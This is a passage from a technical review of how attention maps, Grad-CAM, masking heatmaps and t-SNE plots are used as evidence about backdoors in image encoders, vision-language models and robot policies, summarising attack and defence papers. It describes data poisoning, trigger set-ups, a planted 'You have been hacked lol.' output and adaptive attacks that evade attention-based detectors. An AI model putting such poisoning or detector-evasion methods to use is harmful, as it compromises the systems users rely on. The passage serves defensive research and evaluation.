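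$$R=\tilde{A}_{12}\,\tilde{A}_{11}\cdots\tilde{A}_{1},\qquad \tilde{A}_\ell=\tfrac12\left(A_\ell+I\right)$$

The map is the class token's row of R. If other positions attended to the trigger in earlier layers and the class token then attended to those positions, rollout assigns part of that attention to the trigger's cell, which raw attention does not. However, rollout assumes an equal split between A and I and leaves out the MLPs.

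An image's raw map and rollout map are the same whether we want to know why the encoder matched it to "banana" or why it did not match it to "dog". In 2021, Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf introduced a class-specific alternative. It uses gradients, which measure how much the score of a chosen class would change if an attention weight changed slightly. The method multiplies these gradients by relevance values traced back from the output, keeps only the positive products, averages them over heads and combines the layers much as rollout does. A later version uses the attention weights in place of the relevance values. For a triggered photograph of a dog, either version may highlight the trigger in the map for "banana" and the dog in the map for "dog".

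Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017 for convolutional networks, uses features and gradients rather than attention weights. It takes the features at one layer, which form a stack of grids, and weights each grid by the average gradient of the chosen class score with respect to that grid. It then sums the weighted grids and keeps the positive part. In a vision transformer whose embedding comes from the class token, the features must come from before the last attention stage, because the patch features after that stage don't affect the embedding.

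These four methods can give different maps for the same encoder and image. A figure captioned "attention" is hard to interpret unless the paper names the method, the layer and, for the last two methods, the class.

### The trigger-attention share

A number beside the map would avoid most of these problems. Let T be the set of cells that contain any part of the trigger, and let ā_j be the weight of cell j averaged over the heads. The trigger-attention share is

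$$S=\frac{\sum_{j\in T}\bar a_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{49}\bar a_j}$$

In the dog example, the share of the class token's attention that goes to the trigger's cell rises from 1.4% before the trigger is added to 20.4% after. Uniform attention would give the cell 2.0%, so it receives about ten times an equal share. Dividing by the uniform value also lets us compare triggers that touch different numbers of cells, and compare a ViT-B/32 with a ViT-B/16.

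On its own, a share of 20.4% says little about the backdoor. Like the distance between embeddings, it needs comparisons: the same cells in the clean image, and both images in a reference encoder. The increase due to the backdoor is then

$$\Delta=\left(S^{\text{backdoored}}_{\text{triggered}}-S^{\text{backdoored}}_{\text{clean}}\right)-\left(S^{\text{reference}}_{\text{triggered}}-S^{\text{reference}}_{\text{clean}}\right)$$

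If the reference encoder's share rose from 1.4% to 12%, Δ would be 8.4 percentage points, and more than half of the backdoored encoder's 19-point rise would not be due to the backdoor.

The calculation takes little compute, so it can be run on a few hundred images instead of one, with the trigger in varying positions, to give an average and a spread. The highest share in any single head is also worth reporting, because averaging across heads can hide it, as is the class token's weight on itself. If the class token keeps 90% of its attention on itself, a 50% share of the rest is only 5% of the total. Even a large Δ would show only where the class token's attention goes, which may differ from what determines the embedding.

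### One bird before and after a defence

The best-known map of this kind for a backdoored CLIP encoder comes from Zhang and colleagues. They poisoned OpenAI's released model with BadCLIP, which optimises its trigger, then applied their own defence. The figure shows last-layer attention in the backdoored and defended encoders for one photograph of a bird, with and without the trigger. According to the paper, the backdoored encoder attends to irrelevant parts of the clean photograph, while the defended one attends to the bird. On the triggered photograph, both attend to the trigger, but the defended encoder does so less.

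The paper doesn't give attention weights for the figure or explain how the maps combine heads and scale colours. Its numbers concern the output, where the defence cut BadCLIP's attack success on ImageNet from 99.83% to 2.76%.

The observation about the clean photograph is puzzling because the backdoored encoder classified 61.33% of clean ImageNet images correctly, nearly as many as the original CLIP model (62.01%) and the defended encoder (61.81%). If the backdoored encoder typically attends to irrelevant regions, this evidently did little harm to its classifications. Such attention might also be normal for CLIP. The original model's map of the same bird would help settle this, but the figure doesn't include it. The original model's map of the triggered photograph would be just as useful, because BadCLIP's trigger is tuned on a clean CLIP model and may well attract attention in an encoder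 without a backdoor.

The defence also changes what the attention weights mean. It leaves the encoder's weights unchanged and adds 50 trainable vectors, known as prompts, to the positions in all but the first few layers. The class token of the defended ViT-B/32 therefore spreads its attention over 100 positions in the last layer, and the uniform weight drops from 2% to 1%. If the prompts take half of the attention and the relative weights of the image cells stay the same, the weight of every cell is halved, including the trigger's. A trigger that looks dimmer after the defence could reflect a real change or just this dilution. The trigger-attention share would distinguish the two, because it divides by the attention on image cells only.

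In the figure, the defended encoder still attends to the trigger, even though the trigger almost never produces the target class. Its zero-shot accuracy on triggered images is 53.90%, close to a clean model's 55.34%. If the bird image is typical, an encoder can attend visibly to a trigger that no longer has much effect on its classifications.

### Finding triggers with Grad-CAM and with masks

Two defences from 2023 for encoders trained without captions use heatmaps to search whole training sets for poisoned images, which tests the heatmaps on a much larger scale. Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues introduced one of them, PatchSearch, in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*. They followed the set-up of Saha and colleagues on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and pasted a 50-by-50-pixel trigger onto half the images in one class, about 650 of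 some 127,000 training images. This trigger covers about 5% of the image, ten times the area of a 16-by-16-pixel trigger.

Grad-CAM needs a class score, and these encoders have no classes. Tejankar and colleagues sorted the embeddings of the training images into 1,000 clusters and used an image's similarity to the centre of its cluster as the score. From each image they examined, they cut out the 60-by-60-pixel window where the map was brightest and pasted it onto 1,000 other images. If many of these moved to the first image's cluster, the window probably contained a trigger. They then used the 20 most suspicious windows to train a classifier to look for the trigger in the whole training set.

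*Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (Qian, Xue and colleagues, 2023) replaces Grad-CAM with masking. Its method, PoisonCAM, blacks out 256 different windows of an image, one at a time. A mask scores 1 if the image moves to another cluster. Otherwise its score depends on how far the image moves from the cluster's centre. Each pixel's value on the map is the average score of the masks that covered it. The paper calls the result a "trigger attention map", although the method uses no attention weights and would work for any encoder.

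In one comparison, with Rottweiler as the target class, 96% of the top 100 windows that PoisonCAM retrieved contained the trigger, compared with 3% for PatchSearch. Qian and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is bad at finding triggers in this setting. But the two papers' detection results conflict. All the figures below are averages over ten target classes for a ViT-B trained with MoCo-v3. Recall is the share of poisoned images that the defense removed, and precision is the share of removed images that were poisoned.

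| Images poisoned | Method | Source of the figures | Recall | Precision | Images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | PatchSearch | Tejankar and colleagues | 98.8% | 48.3% | 1,567 |
| 0.5% | PatchSearch | Qian and colleagues | 84.4% | 5.4% | 12,808 |
| 0.5% | PoisonCAM | Qian and colleagues | 98.7% | 49.3% | 1,571 |
| 1.0% | PatchSearch | Tejankar and colleagues | 99.0% | 59.5% | 2,368 |
| 1.0% | PatchSearch | Qian and colleagues | 99.0% | 20.9% | 10,741 |
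| 1.0% | PoisonCAM | Qian and colleagues | 99.1% | 64.3% | 2,215 |

Qian and colleagues ran the published PatchSearch code on encoders they had trained, because Tejankar and colleagues had not released theirs. PatchSearch did far worse in this rerun than in the original paper. PoisonCAM has no real advantage over the original PatchSearch figures at the lower poisoning rate and leads by about 5 points of precision at the higher one. The reason for the poor rerun is unclear, so these results are weak evidence that masking finds triggers better than Grad-CAM does.

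Good detection results also don't show that the maps are usually right. PatchSearch scores about 8,000 images and needs only 20 good windows, and the pasting test discards most bad ones, so Grad-CAM could miss the trigger in many poisoned images without spoiling the search. When Tejankar and colleagues skipped the final classifier and ranked every training image by its score, precision at high recall was very low in some cases, as one would expect if the maps missed the trigger in a fair number of images.

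### Deeper layers in robotic policies

Last-layer maps can't show at which layer the trigger first attracts attention. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) compare several layers in *When Attention Betrays*. They backdoored OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, two models that turn a camera image and an instruction into robot movements. The triggers were a red bottle cap, a circular block and a checkerboard image, all physically present in the scene. The data consisted of 1,600 demonstrations of four tasks, such as grasping a can and shaking hands, on four robots. When the researchers poisoned 30% of the training data and the checkerboard covered 10% of the view, the trigger caused an unsafe movement in 90% to 97% of trials, with 30 trials per task.

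In the shallow layers, attention looked much the same with and without the trigger. In the deeper layers, it shifted from the objects needed for the task to the trigger. The paper shows this in a figure with heatmaps but gives no attention weights for it.

Li and colleagues built a defence on this observation, and its results offer indirect evidence. The defence flags image positions whose final vectors are unusual, keeps those that also attract a lot of attention in the middle and deep layers, and reconstructs that part of the image without the trigger. It measures attention by averaging the rows of all positions, whereas the usual map uses only the class token's row. Each version's score is the average of its success rate on clean trials and the share of triggered trials in which the attack failed. Over the four tasks, the full defence averaged 87.5 out of 100, compared with 78.8 without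 the attention step and 57.5 without the step that flags unusual vectors. So attention in the deeper layers helps to locate the trigger, though less than the vectors themselves do.

A shift in the deeper layers may have a cause other than a backdoor. A checkerboard that takes up a tenth of the view is prominent, and a clean policy might attend to it too. Zhang and colleagues found a related effect in CLIP by comparing the class token's state for an image and an altered copy at each layer. In the deeper layers, the two states were much less similar than in a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet, both with triggers and with ordinary changes such as noise and blur. Separating the backdoor's effect from this general sensitivity would require attention maps from the same layers of a clean policy that sees the same checkerboard.

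### Attention in language models that read images

Several recent defences rely on attention in vision-language models. In these systems, an image encoder turns the picture into a few hundred vectors, and a small network called an adapter translates them for a language model, which processes them along with the user's text. These studies measure attention in the language model, so their findings don't transfer directly to an image encoder.

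Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, use attention to sort training data. Their method, Believe Your Eyes or BYE, first fine-tunes the model on the suspect data, poisoned examples included. It then runs the model on the same data, extracts the attention that goes to the image in every layer, and computes its entropy, a measure of how widely the attention is spread. If p_j is the share that goes to image position j, the entropy is

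$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$$

The entropy of an attention map with 49 positions, using natural logarithms, is 3.89 if attention is uniform and 2.63 if one position gets half of the attention and the others share the rest equally. Rong and colleagues observed that attention to the image collapses onto a small area in poisoned examples. BYE therefore separates the examples by entropy, without labels or clean data, and removes the suspicious group.

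Entropy is useful in practice because it can be measured without knowing where the trigger is, but this makes it weaker evidence about what the model responds to. A photograph of one small bird in an empty sky might also concentrate attention and lower the entropy.

In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the adapter of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, on 3,000 examples, half of which had a trigger and the answer "You have been hacked lol." For each attention head, they divided the attention on the image by the attention on the user's prompt, measured from the position that produces the next word. In the middle layers of such models, images usually get much less attention than text. Triggered images reversed this, and with a patch trigger the extra attention went to the positions that contained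 the patch.

The image encoder in these experiments has no backdoor, since the attack changes only the adapter. The language model still attends strongly to the trigger, so an unmodified encoder must pass on enough information about the trigger for the rest of the system to react to it. If a company finds strong attention to a trigger in its vision-language model, it can't conclude that the encoder it downloaded was poisoned.

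The defence, CleanSight, collects these ratios from three middle layers and flags an image if they differ too much from those of clean images. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues averaged the heads first, the method separated clean and triggered images less reliably, which is direct evidence that averaging can discard useful information, at least in this kind of model.

*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* reports detection rates in its supplement. For questions about images from the VQAv2 dataset, CleanSight flagged all images with a 30-pixel patch trigger and wrongly flagged 4% of clean ones. With a blended trigger, it flagged all triggered images and 5% of clean ones. When only 1% of the training examples were poisoned, it still flagged 97% of images with the blended trigger.

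The supplement also covers attackers who know about the defence and add a training penalty to keep the attention ratio close to normal. CleanSight still caught between 93% and 100% of triggered images, depending on the trigger. By contrast, Lyu describes an attack on text models that trains some heads to concentrate attention on the trigger, which makes the backdoor more effective. The strength of the attention on a trigger therefore depends partly on how the attacker trained the model, so results from one attack may not hold for another.

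### Triggers that cover the whole image

A blended trigger changes every cell, so the set T contains all 49 cells and the trigger-attention share is always 100%. A map can't show attention moving from the dog to the trigger, because the dog's cells also contain the trigger. If the brightest area is still the dog, the class token may be attending to the dog, the noise on top of it, or both.

One can still measure how much the map changes. If p_j and p′_j are the shares of attention that cell j gets in the clean and the triggered image, then

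$$D=\frac12\sum_{j=1}^{49}\lvert p'_j-p_j\rvert$$

is the fraction of attention that moved to other cells. It is 0 if the maps are identical and 1 if they have no cell in common. As with the share, one has to subtract the value for a reference encoder. A value near zero would not rule out a backdoor, since the class token could read the trigger from the same cells it normally attends to.

Some whole-image triggers do produce bright spots. The blended trigger used by Zhang, Yang and colleagues is a faint picture of Hello Kitty, and their figure marks places where attention to it spikes. This picture has distinct parts, unlike the fixed noise pattern in the CleanCLIP experiments. But the spikes can't be checked against the trigger's location, as they can for a patch, because the trigger covers the whole image. The ratio of image to text attention avoids this problem by adding up attention over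 the whole image, but an image encoder has no text to compare with. PatchSearch is designed only for patch triggers, since it looks for one small window that produces the backdoor's effect.

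## Whether attention on the trigger explains the output

Suppose a researcher measures the map carefully. Over a few hundred photographs, the class token of the backdoored encoder gives the trigger's cells far more attention than the class token of a reference encoder does. The usual argument from there has three steps:

1. In the last layer, the class token attends mostly to the trigger.
2. The class token's final state becomes the embedding.
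3. Therefore the trigger determines the embedding.

The measurement supports the first step, and the second is a fact about the architecture. The third depends on four further assumptions, each of which can fail: that a cell's weight measures how much the cell adds to the class token, that the trigger's cell holds information about the trigger and little else, that clean encoders don't attend to such cells anyway, and that last-layer attention supplies most of the embedding's content.

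### A weight is not a contribution

An attention weight sets how much the class token takes from a position. What it takes is a third vector, the value vector, which each head computes from the position alongside the key. The class token receives from head h the sum

$$o_h=\sum_{j} a_{h,j}\,v_{h,j}$$

where a is the weight and v the value vector. Suppose the trigger's cell has a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1. It adds a vector of length 0.06. A cell on the dog with a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 4 adds one of length 0.2, more than three times as long, although the trigger's cell has twelve times the weight on the map.

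There is a cheap repair for this. The network computes the value vectors anyway, so a researcher can multiply each weight by the length of its value vector and map the product. But a long contribution may still have no effect on the classification if it points in an irrelevant direction, and two contributions can cancel. A better quantity is

$$c_{h,j}=a_{h,j}\,(W_h v_{h,j})\cdot u$$

Here W_h is the matrix that converts the head's output back to the class token's 768 numbers, and u is the direction that moves the class token toward "banana" relative to "dog". Even this covers only the direct effect, because an MLP and a rescaling step follow.

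Training adjusts attention weights and value vectors together, so it is reasonable to guess that poisoned training would probably not direct attention to the trigger if this had no effect on the output. The softmax weakens that inference. It makes a head's weights add up to 1, so even a head that extracts nothing useful from an image must put its attention somewhere, and attention on a cell with a tiny value vector has little effect on the output.

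Attention can reveal little about an outcome. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a language model that had been told not to use a particular word and sometimes used it anyway. In the cases with the strongest pull towards the word, the mention of the word in the instruction got 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it succeeded. The words "Do not" got 0.6% both times. These are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide a few heads that behaved differently. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' study of CLIP, the defended encoder still attended to the trigger in a photograph of a bird, even though that trigger rarely changed the classification.

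### What a cell holds by the last layer

Earlier layers mix information across positions, so the vector at the trigger's position may describe more than the trigger. For example, in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) backdoored BERT, a text encoder whose class token works much like a vision transformer's. They trained it to output a fixed vector whenever a sentence contained a trigger word, such as "uw", which BERT splits into two pieces, "u" and "w".

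For the sentence "I love the uw movie", the class token attended strongly to "u" in layers 7 to 12 and hardly at all to "w" in most layers. But when Shen and colleagues inserted "u" alone, the encoder never produced the malicious output, however often they repeated it. The last-layer map would therefore mislead readers into thinking that "u" activates the backdoor. The maps of the first three layers suggest an explanation. In those layers, "u" attended to "w", so the position of "u" probably already carried the information that a "w" comes next when the class token attended to it.

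Shen and colleagues also compared the vectors at different positions in the second-last layer, using the trigger "Don Quixote", which BERT splits into four pieces. These four vectors were very similar in the backdoored model but not in the clean one. The pieces seem to have come to share information about the whole trigger.

They conclude that manipulating attention scores is the leading factor in the attack's success. Their example supports a modest version of this, because the backdoored model's map highlighted part of the real trigger and the clean model's map of the same sentence did not. In an image, one cell of a ViT-B/32 is twice as wide as a typical patch trigger, so the equivalents of "u" and "w" would often be in the same cell and the map would look exactly right. The example refutes only the inference that whatever the map highlights is enough to cause the output.

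Mixing can also hide a trigger. If the dog's cells picked up the trigger's effect in earlier layers, the last-layer map could show a bright dog and a dim trigger even though the backdoor works perfectly. How often this happens in image encoders is an empirical question. Each position carries its own vector forward from layer to layer, so a cell's final vector usually retains some of its original content, but the map doesn't show how much.

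### Bright background patches in clean encoders

Clean vision transformers often attend to patches that seem to contain nothing of interest. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traces this to positions whose vectors become unusually long inside the network. These positions occur mainly in uninformative background areas, such as a plain stretch of wall, and the network reuses them for internal computations. Darcet and colleagues found them in networks trained with and without labels. When they trained networks with a few extra positions, called registers, that belong to no part of the image, the networks used the registers for these computations instead, and the attention maps became smoother.

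In the summary given by *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025), a vector counted as long if its length exceeded 150, and the affected patches usually resembled their neighbours from the start. Their final vectors were worse than others for reconstructing the patch's appearance, but better for tasks that require information about the whole image. A bright patch of this kind may therefore store information about the entire picture, including the dog.

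*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the long vectors to particular neurons and removes the vectors from the image patches by editing those neurons' activations, without retraining. Whether an encoder has long vectors depends on the definition. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) calls a position an outlier if its vector is among the longest 2% for that model, so every encoder has some, and a ViT-B/32 with 49 cells has about one per image.

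This may be why the backdoored CLIP encoder in Zhang and colleagues' figure attended to irrelevant parts of a clean photograph even though its accuracy was almost normal.

The background attention seen in clean encoders is less likely to explain a bright spot on the trigger itself. A 16-pixel trigger placed at random touches about two of the 49 cells on average, so it would land on a particular background cell only about 4% of the time. If the bright spot moves with the trigger, chance overlap can't be the reason. Overlap is a bigger worry when a figure shows only one photograph, especially if the trigger is always in the same corner and that corner is usually sky.

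### Routes around last-layer attention

The last layer adds to the class token's vector; it does not compute the vector afresh. Write x for the class token's state when it enters the layer, A for the attention stage and M for the MLP. Apart from rescaling, the state that leaves the layer is

$$y=x+A(x,\text{cells})+M\big(x+A(x,\text{cells})\big)$$

The last-layer map describes only the middle term. Suppose we measure how far each term moves the class token towards "banana" and away from "dog", and get 3 for x, 0.2 for the attention stage and 1 for the MLP. Even if all of the 0.2 came from the trigger's cell, last-layer attention would directly account for only about 5% of the shift. Most of the shift would come from earlier layers, through x.

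Any information about the trigger in the embedding must have reached the class token through attention in some layer, because the class token starts out the same for every image and an MLP processes each position separately. The same is true of information about the dog, or anything else in the picture that affects the embedding, and it holds for every working backdoor in this architecture. This fact therefore can't be used to tell one mechanism from another or to single out the last layer.

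Attention can also result from what earlier MLPs did. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, neurons create the long vectors, which then attract attention. In a backdoored encoder, an MLP might similarly detect the trigger's pattern and change the vector at that position so that later heads attend to it.

Shen and colleagues combined the transformer layers of their backdoored text encoder with the word vectors of the clean one. On triggered sentences, the output had a cosine similarity of 1.00 with that of the full backdoored model. The opposite combination gave −0.02. The backdoor is therefore in the transformer layers, not the table of word vectors. Those layers contain both attention and MLPs, and separating their effects takes more selective interventions.

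### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers who study text argued at length about the same inference. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examined classifiers that process text with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that passes information along the sentence in both directions, and then average the resulting vectors using attention weights. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

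Jain and Wallace compared the ranking of words by attention with their ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each word. For film reviews, the average rank correlation was 0.37, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. For distinguishing posts about baseball from posts about hockey, it was about 0.1. They also constructed alternative attention weights. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 with both. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output for this review by a median of 0.006.

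Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the correlations but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen these separately for each text and inserted them by hand, whereas a model computes its weights with components it learned along with the rest of its parameters. Nobody had shown that a single model could produce such weights for all texts. Even if one could, Wiegreffe and Pinter argued, a second explanation would not make the first false, because attention offers an explanation but not necessarily the only one.

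Wiegreffe and Pinter also ran tests of their own. They fixed the weights to be equal for all words and retrained, to see whether a task needed attention at all. They trained a model to produce alternative weights consistently across a dataset. Finally, they gave different sets of weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation, on the theory that weights which really track importance should help it. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1:

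| Task | Original model, learned weights | Original model, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, learned weights | Simple network, alternative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes diagnosis | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

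The learned weights helped the simple network on every task, so they are not arbitrary. The alternative weights were much worse on three of the four tasks. But in the original model, the gap between learned and equal weights is small on several datasets. It was so small on two news datasets that Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those datasets, since attention can't explain much in a model that performs about as well without it.

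Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, describes later work that disputes the use of correlations, because low agreement between two measures doesn't show which one is wrong. Other work described there finds attention more explanatory on some language tasks than on others. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) took only tasks where attention agrees with measured importance and tested whether showing it to people increased their trust in the model and their reliance on it. They concluded that attention did not work as an explanation. However, their test measured users' responses, and a correct map could fail it too.

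Part of this carries over to images. Jain and Wallace repeated their comparison with a network that does not mix information between words before averaging. The correlation rose to about 0.65 for both datasets, from 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for the sports posts. So attention agreed with importance much better when each position held information only about its own word. A vision transformer's last layer is more like the original network, in which each position also held information about other words.

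The image encoder is in one respect a harder case than either side considered. In those text classifiers, only the attention-weighted average reached the output layer, whereas a class token also carries information from earlier layers. Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence also supports only the modest claim that attention on the trigger can be a partial explanation of the embedding. The claim that the encoder responds to the trigger and not to the content requires that attention to be the full explanation, which neither side argued for.

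Wiegreffe and Pinter's controls would be easy to apply to backdoored encoders. They trained eight models that differed only in their random starting point to see how much attention varied between them, and on one task it varied a lot. The counterpart of their equal-weights test would be to fix the class token's last-layer attention weights at 2% per position and measure attack success again.

### Comparing maps with those of a random network

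A map can look convincing without depending on the model at all. An edge detector, for example, produces a neat outline of a dog from the photograph alone. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, introduced two tests for saliency maps, a general term for heatmaps of what influenced an output. One test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, either all at once, cumulatively from layer to layer, or in a single layer at a time, and compares the maps before and after. The other trains a network on shuffled labels, which teach it nothing real about the classes, and compares its maps with those of the original network. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the original network learned.

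Several popular methods did poorly. According to Chaszczewicz, only two of the methods tested passed both checks completely. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) gives guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as examples of methods whose maps did not depend on the model's parameters. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient map but discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by a Grad-CAM map.

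Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images could produce such failures. In a picture of a single handwritten digit on a blank background, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so the maps from a trained network and a random one may look alike even if the method is sound. They built tasks in which the correct map would differ from the obvious one. In one task, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while a random network's maps covered both photographs. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a useful map must depend on the model, but they doubt that passing the test means much.

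The checks are still used for transformers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised its own model layer by layer, starting with the deepest, and found little similarity between the old and new maps. A raw attention map would probably pass too, because its weights come directly from learned matrices. But passing would show only that the map depends on the encoder's training, most of which had nothing to do with the backdoor. The reference encoder is a more relevant comparison than a random network for a claim about a backdoor, because it has learned everything except the backdoor.

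Yona and Greenfeld's criticism applies to that comparison too, because a clean encoder may also attend to a checkerboard on an empty sky. The two maps can differ more when the photograph contains a dog and a bicycle as well as the checkerboard.

### Finding a defect nobody has mentioned

Someone who downloads an encoder doesn't know what the trigger is, or whether there is one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a close equivalent of this situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained convolutional networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and added a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They then added the signal to images the network had assigned to other classes. They classed the network as defective if more than 85%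 of these images moved to the signal's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did. This percentage is essentially an attack success rate.

They then compared heatmaps from four gradient-based methods, using a similarity score on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table shows the range over the four methods for the hospital tag:

| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
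|---|---|---|---|
| Defective network's map of a tagged image, with a map that marks only the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Normal network's map of a tagged image, with a map that marks only the tag | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Defective network's map of an untagged image, with the normal network's map of it | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

The second row is the strongest evidence against relying on the usual picture, because normal networks, whose classifications did not depend on the tag, also produced maps that highlighted it. For dogs, the plain gradient map matched the tag slightly better in the normal network (0.76) than in the defective one (0.71). A researcher who showed only the defective network's map would be showing a highlighted tag that the normal network could also have produced.

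The third row represents a user who has only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these maps don't reveal the defect. The scores alone don't quite establish this, because many are low enough to mean that the maps looked different. But a user would also have to know how much the maps of two normal networks differ, and most users have no second network.

A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, supports the conclusion more directly. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only one group received a warning beforehand about possible spurious signals. For the defective classifier, the median rating was 4 without any explanation. With a gradient heatmap, it was 3 whether or not participants had the warning, so people were less enthusiastic but did not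 reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only when participants had the warning and also saw results from a method that tests a concept chosen by the user. That method works only if the user already suspects the right concept.

In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) addressed the missing baseline. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random seed, and compared 24 abnormal ones with them, including six with backdoors. If z is the suspect network's map of an image and z_1 to z_12 are the normal networks' maps, the anomaly score is

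$$A=\frac{\text{average distance from } z \text{ to the } z_i}{\text{average distance between the } z_i}$$

A method counted as detecting a backdoored network if the network's average score over 50 ordinary test images was higher than that of every normal network. A separate test mixed 40 ordinary images with 40 that contained the trigger and measured how often a triggered image scored higher than an ordinary one. Random scores would give 50%.

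| Method | Backdoored networks detected from ordinary images | Triggered image scored higher than ordinary image |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 3 of 6 | 95–99% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 of 6 | 96–100% |
| Guided backpropagation | 4 of 6 | 100% |
| Integrated gradients | 1 of 6 | 94–99% |

The four heatmap methods did almost perfectly when the images contained the trigger. Without it, they missed between two and five of the six backdoors. A fifth method, which instead draws a picture of what a layer responds to, detected all six from ordinary images but was much worse than the heatmaps at picking out images that contained the trigger.

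The detection results are also fragile. Denain and Steinhardt used a neural network to measure the distance between maps, and guided backpropagation detected four backdoors with one network but one or five with others. They also consider their tests easy. Real suspect networks differ from the available normal networks in more than a random seed, and half of the backdoors they tested came from poisoning 30% to 50% of the training data, compared with 0.05% in the CleanCLIP experiments on models trained from scratch.

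Both studies used convolutional classifiers and gradient-based maps, so they did not test how well last-layer attention would perform. Attention seems unlikely to do better on clean images, which contain no trigger for the class token to attend to. PatchSearch found unknown triggers with heatmaps, but it had the poisoned training images to search.

More recent work uses backdoors to test the maps. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) plant a known trigger, then replace the pixels that a map ranks highest with the corresponding pixels from the clean image. If the map is accurate, the attack should stop working and the model should predict the original class again. They check for both because a change that merely disrupts the network could remove the target class without restoring the correct one.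 The procedure needs the trigger and a clean copy of every image, so researchers can use it to decide which maps to trust, but users can't use it to find a backdoor. A method that does well on such a benchmark may still produce a misleading map for an encoder of unknown origin, because an attacker can train a model to give misleading maps.

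## How t-SNE plots are made and what they distort

A t-SNE plot is made from the encoder's final embeddings, so it doesn't depend on which layer or head produced the information in them. But t-SNE distorts distances to keep neighbouring points together. A separate cluster of triggered images is therefore fairly good evidence about which images lie closest to each other, but poor evidence about how far the trigger moved them.

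### From embeddings to points on a plane

The method comes from *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* by van der Maaten and Hinton (2008). It first turns the distances between embeddings into probabilities. Let x_i be the embedding of image i. For every other image j, the method computes

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

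which is large for close neighbours of image i and almost zero for distant images. The width σ_i controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. The software chooses it separately for each image, so that all images have the same perplexity:

$$\text{Perp}_i=2^{H_i},\qquad H_i=-\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$$

If the probability is spread equally over 30 images, the perplexity is 30, so perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours that count. The user sets it, typically between 5 and 50. The method then combines the two directions into one number per pair, where n is the number of images:

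$$p_{ij}=\frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

On the plane, image i is a point y_i. The closeness of two points there follows another formula:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

The formula used on the plane, 1/(1 + d²), falls much more slowly with distance than a bell curve. At a distance of 3 it gives 0.1, whereas exp(−d²) gives about 0.0001. The slower formula is used because a plane has less room than a high-dimensional space. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far from one another, but on a plane only three can. Points that were moderately far apart therefore have to move much further apart on the plane, and the slower formula lets them do so with little penalty.

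Finally, the method moves the points to make the two sets of numbers agree. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions:

$$C=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The cost is high when close neighbours end up far apart, and low when distant images end up close together. Its gradient shows how each point should move:

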